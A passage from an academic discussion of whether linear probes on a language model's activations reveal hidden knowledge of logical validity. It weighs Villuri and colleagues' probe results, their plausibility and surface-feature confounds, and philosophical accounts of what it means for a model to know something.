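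Villuri and colleagues suggest that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This fits the small gap that Gekhman and colleagues found in Llama better than the large one they found in Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues measured only which of two answers scored higher, and a threshold that is wrong by the same amount for every answer can't change that, so a bad threshold alone can't explain Gemma's gap.

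### What the probe was reading

Much of the signal behind the probe's 0.96 must have been about how plausible the conclusions were. Most of the invalid conclusions were made by reversing valid ones, for example by adding or removing a negation, and a reversed sentence may sound less plausible by itself. To measure this effect, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusions alone. This probe still scored 0.82, even though validity can't be judged without the premises.

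The rest does seem to depend on the premises. Some invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what to whom. On these, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. In the ant task, the wrong positions were the right answers for other paths, so a position alone didn't show whether it was correct, and the probe without the directions scored exactly 0.5. With the directions, the probe scored 0.70 on short paths, which is modest but can't be explained by the position alone.

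Probes look even less impressive when models write out their own conclusions, as they did in much of the earlier research. Villuri and colleagues predicted whether a written answer was correct from ten visible features, such as its length and whether it was complete. These features did at least as well as probes on the activations, scoring 0.95 in one comparison to the probe's 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many wrong answers without knowing any logic. A successful probe in this setting is therefore no evidence that the activations contain more information about correctness than the visible features do, although they may.

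### Knowing as linear decodability

Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows something, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the activations. This definition, which they take from the idea of usable information, gives them a quantity they can measure. But whether decodability amounts to knowledge is the point in dispute. Their experiment shows where a signal gets lost on its way to the answer, and that finding doesn't depend on calling the signal knowledge.

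Linear decodability is too broad a definition of knowledge. Ravichander and her colleagues decoded tense from networks that had no use for it, and Lampinen and his colleagues decoded an input bit from a network that had never been trained. Under this definition, all of these networks would count as knowing what was decoded. The definition is also too narrow, because a network can use information that no linear probe can read.

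Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria would require more of the small model. Its verdict on a conclusion is fairly accurate and carries over to new forms of argument, but it is less coherent. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every right answer, the model didn't reverse its answers, and its accuracy fell to 38%. The model also makes limited use of the verdict, which raises or lowers the margin but never changes the answer.

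A dispositionalist would notice that the model fails to reject any invalid conclusion when simply asked. They would excuse Stingy Joe's denial because it occurs only in a narrow range of situations. The model's failure is broader, since it also answered YES to everything when the two options were swapped and in every trial with the ant. Yet it was right 81% of the time with four examples, and 90% of the time when it could reason at length before answering. The examples left its ranking largely unchanged, so they seem to have let it use an ability it already had. This looks like one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

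A judgement decoded from a model's internal states may not have existed before the model was asked for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model secretly chooses a number, replies "DONE", and reveals the number later. If the researcher removes all randomness until the last reply, the model is in the same state in every game when she asks for the number. If it still answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it can't have chosen the number beforehand. Similarly, the small model's verdict was barely decodable in its first few layers and took shape in the middle ones, so the model formed the judgement while processing the question, using an ability it already had.

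A better test of whether the small model knows that a conclusion is invalid would avoid the words YES and NO. The researcher could give the model the premises and the conclusion and ask for the next step of the argument. If it knows the conclusion is invalid, it should object to it or build on it less often than on a valid one. If the model does either, she could move its activations along the probe's direction and see whether it then builds on invalid conclusions as readily as on valid ones. She would need to use conclusions with swapped roles, since a model could also avoid building on a sentence because it sounded implausible.
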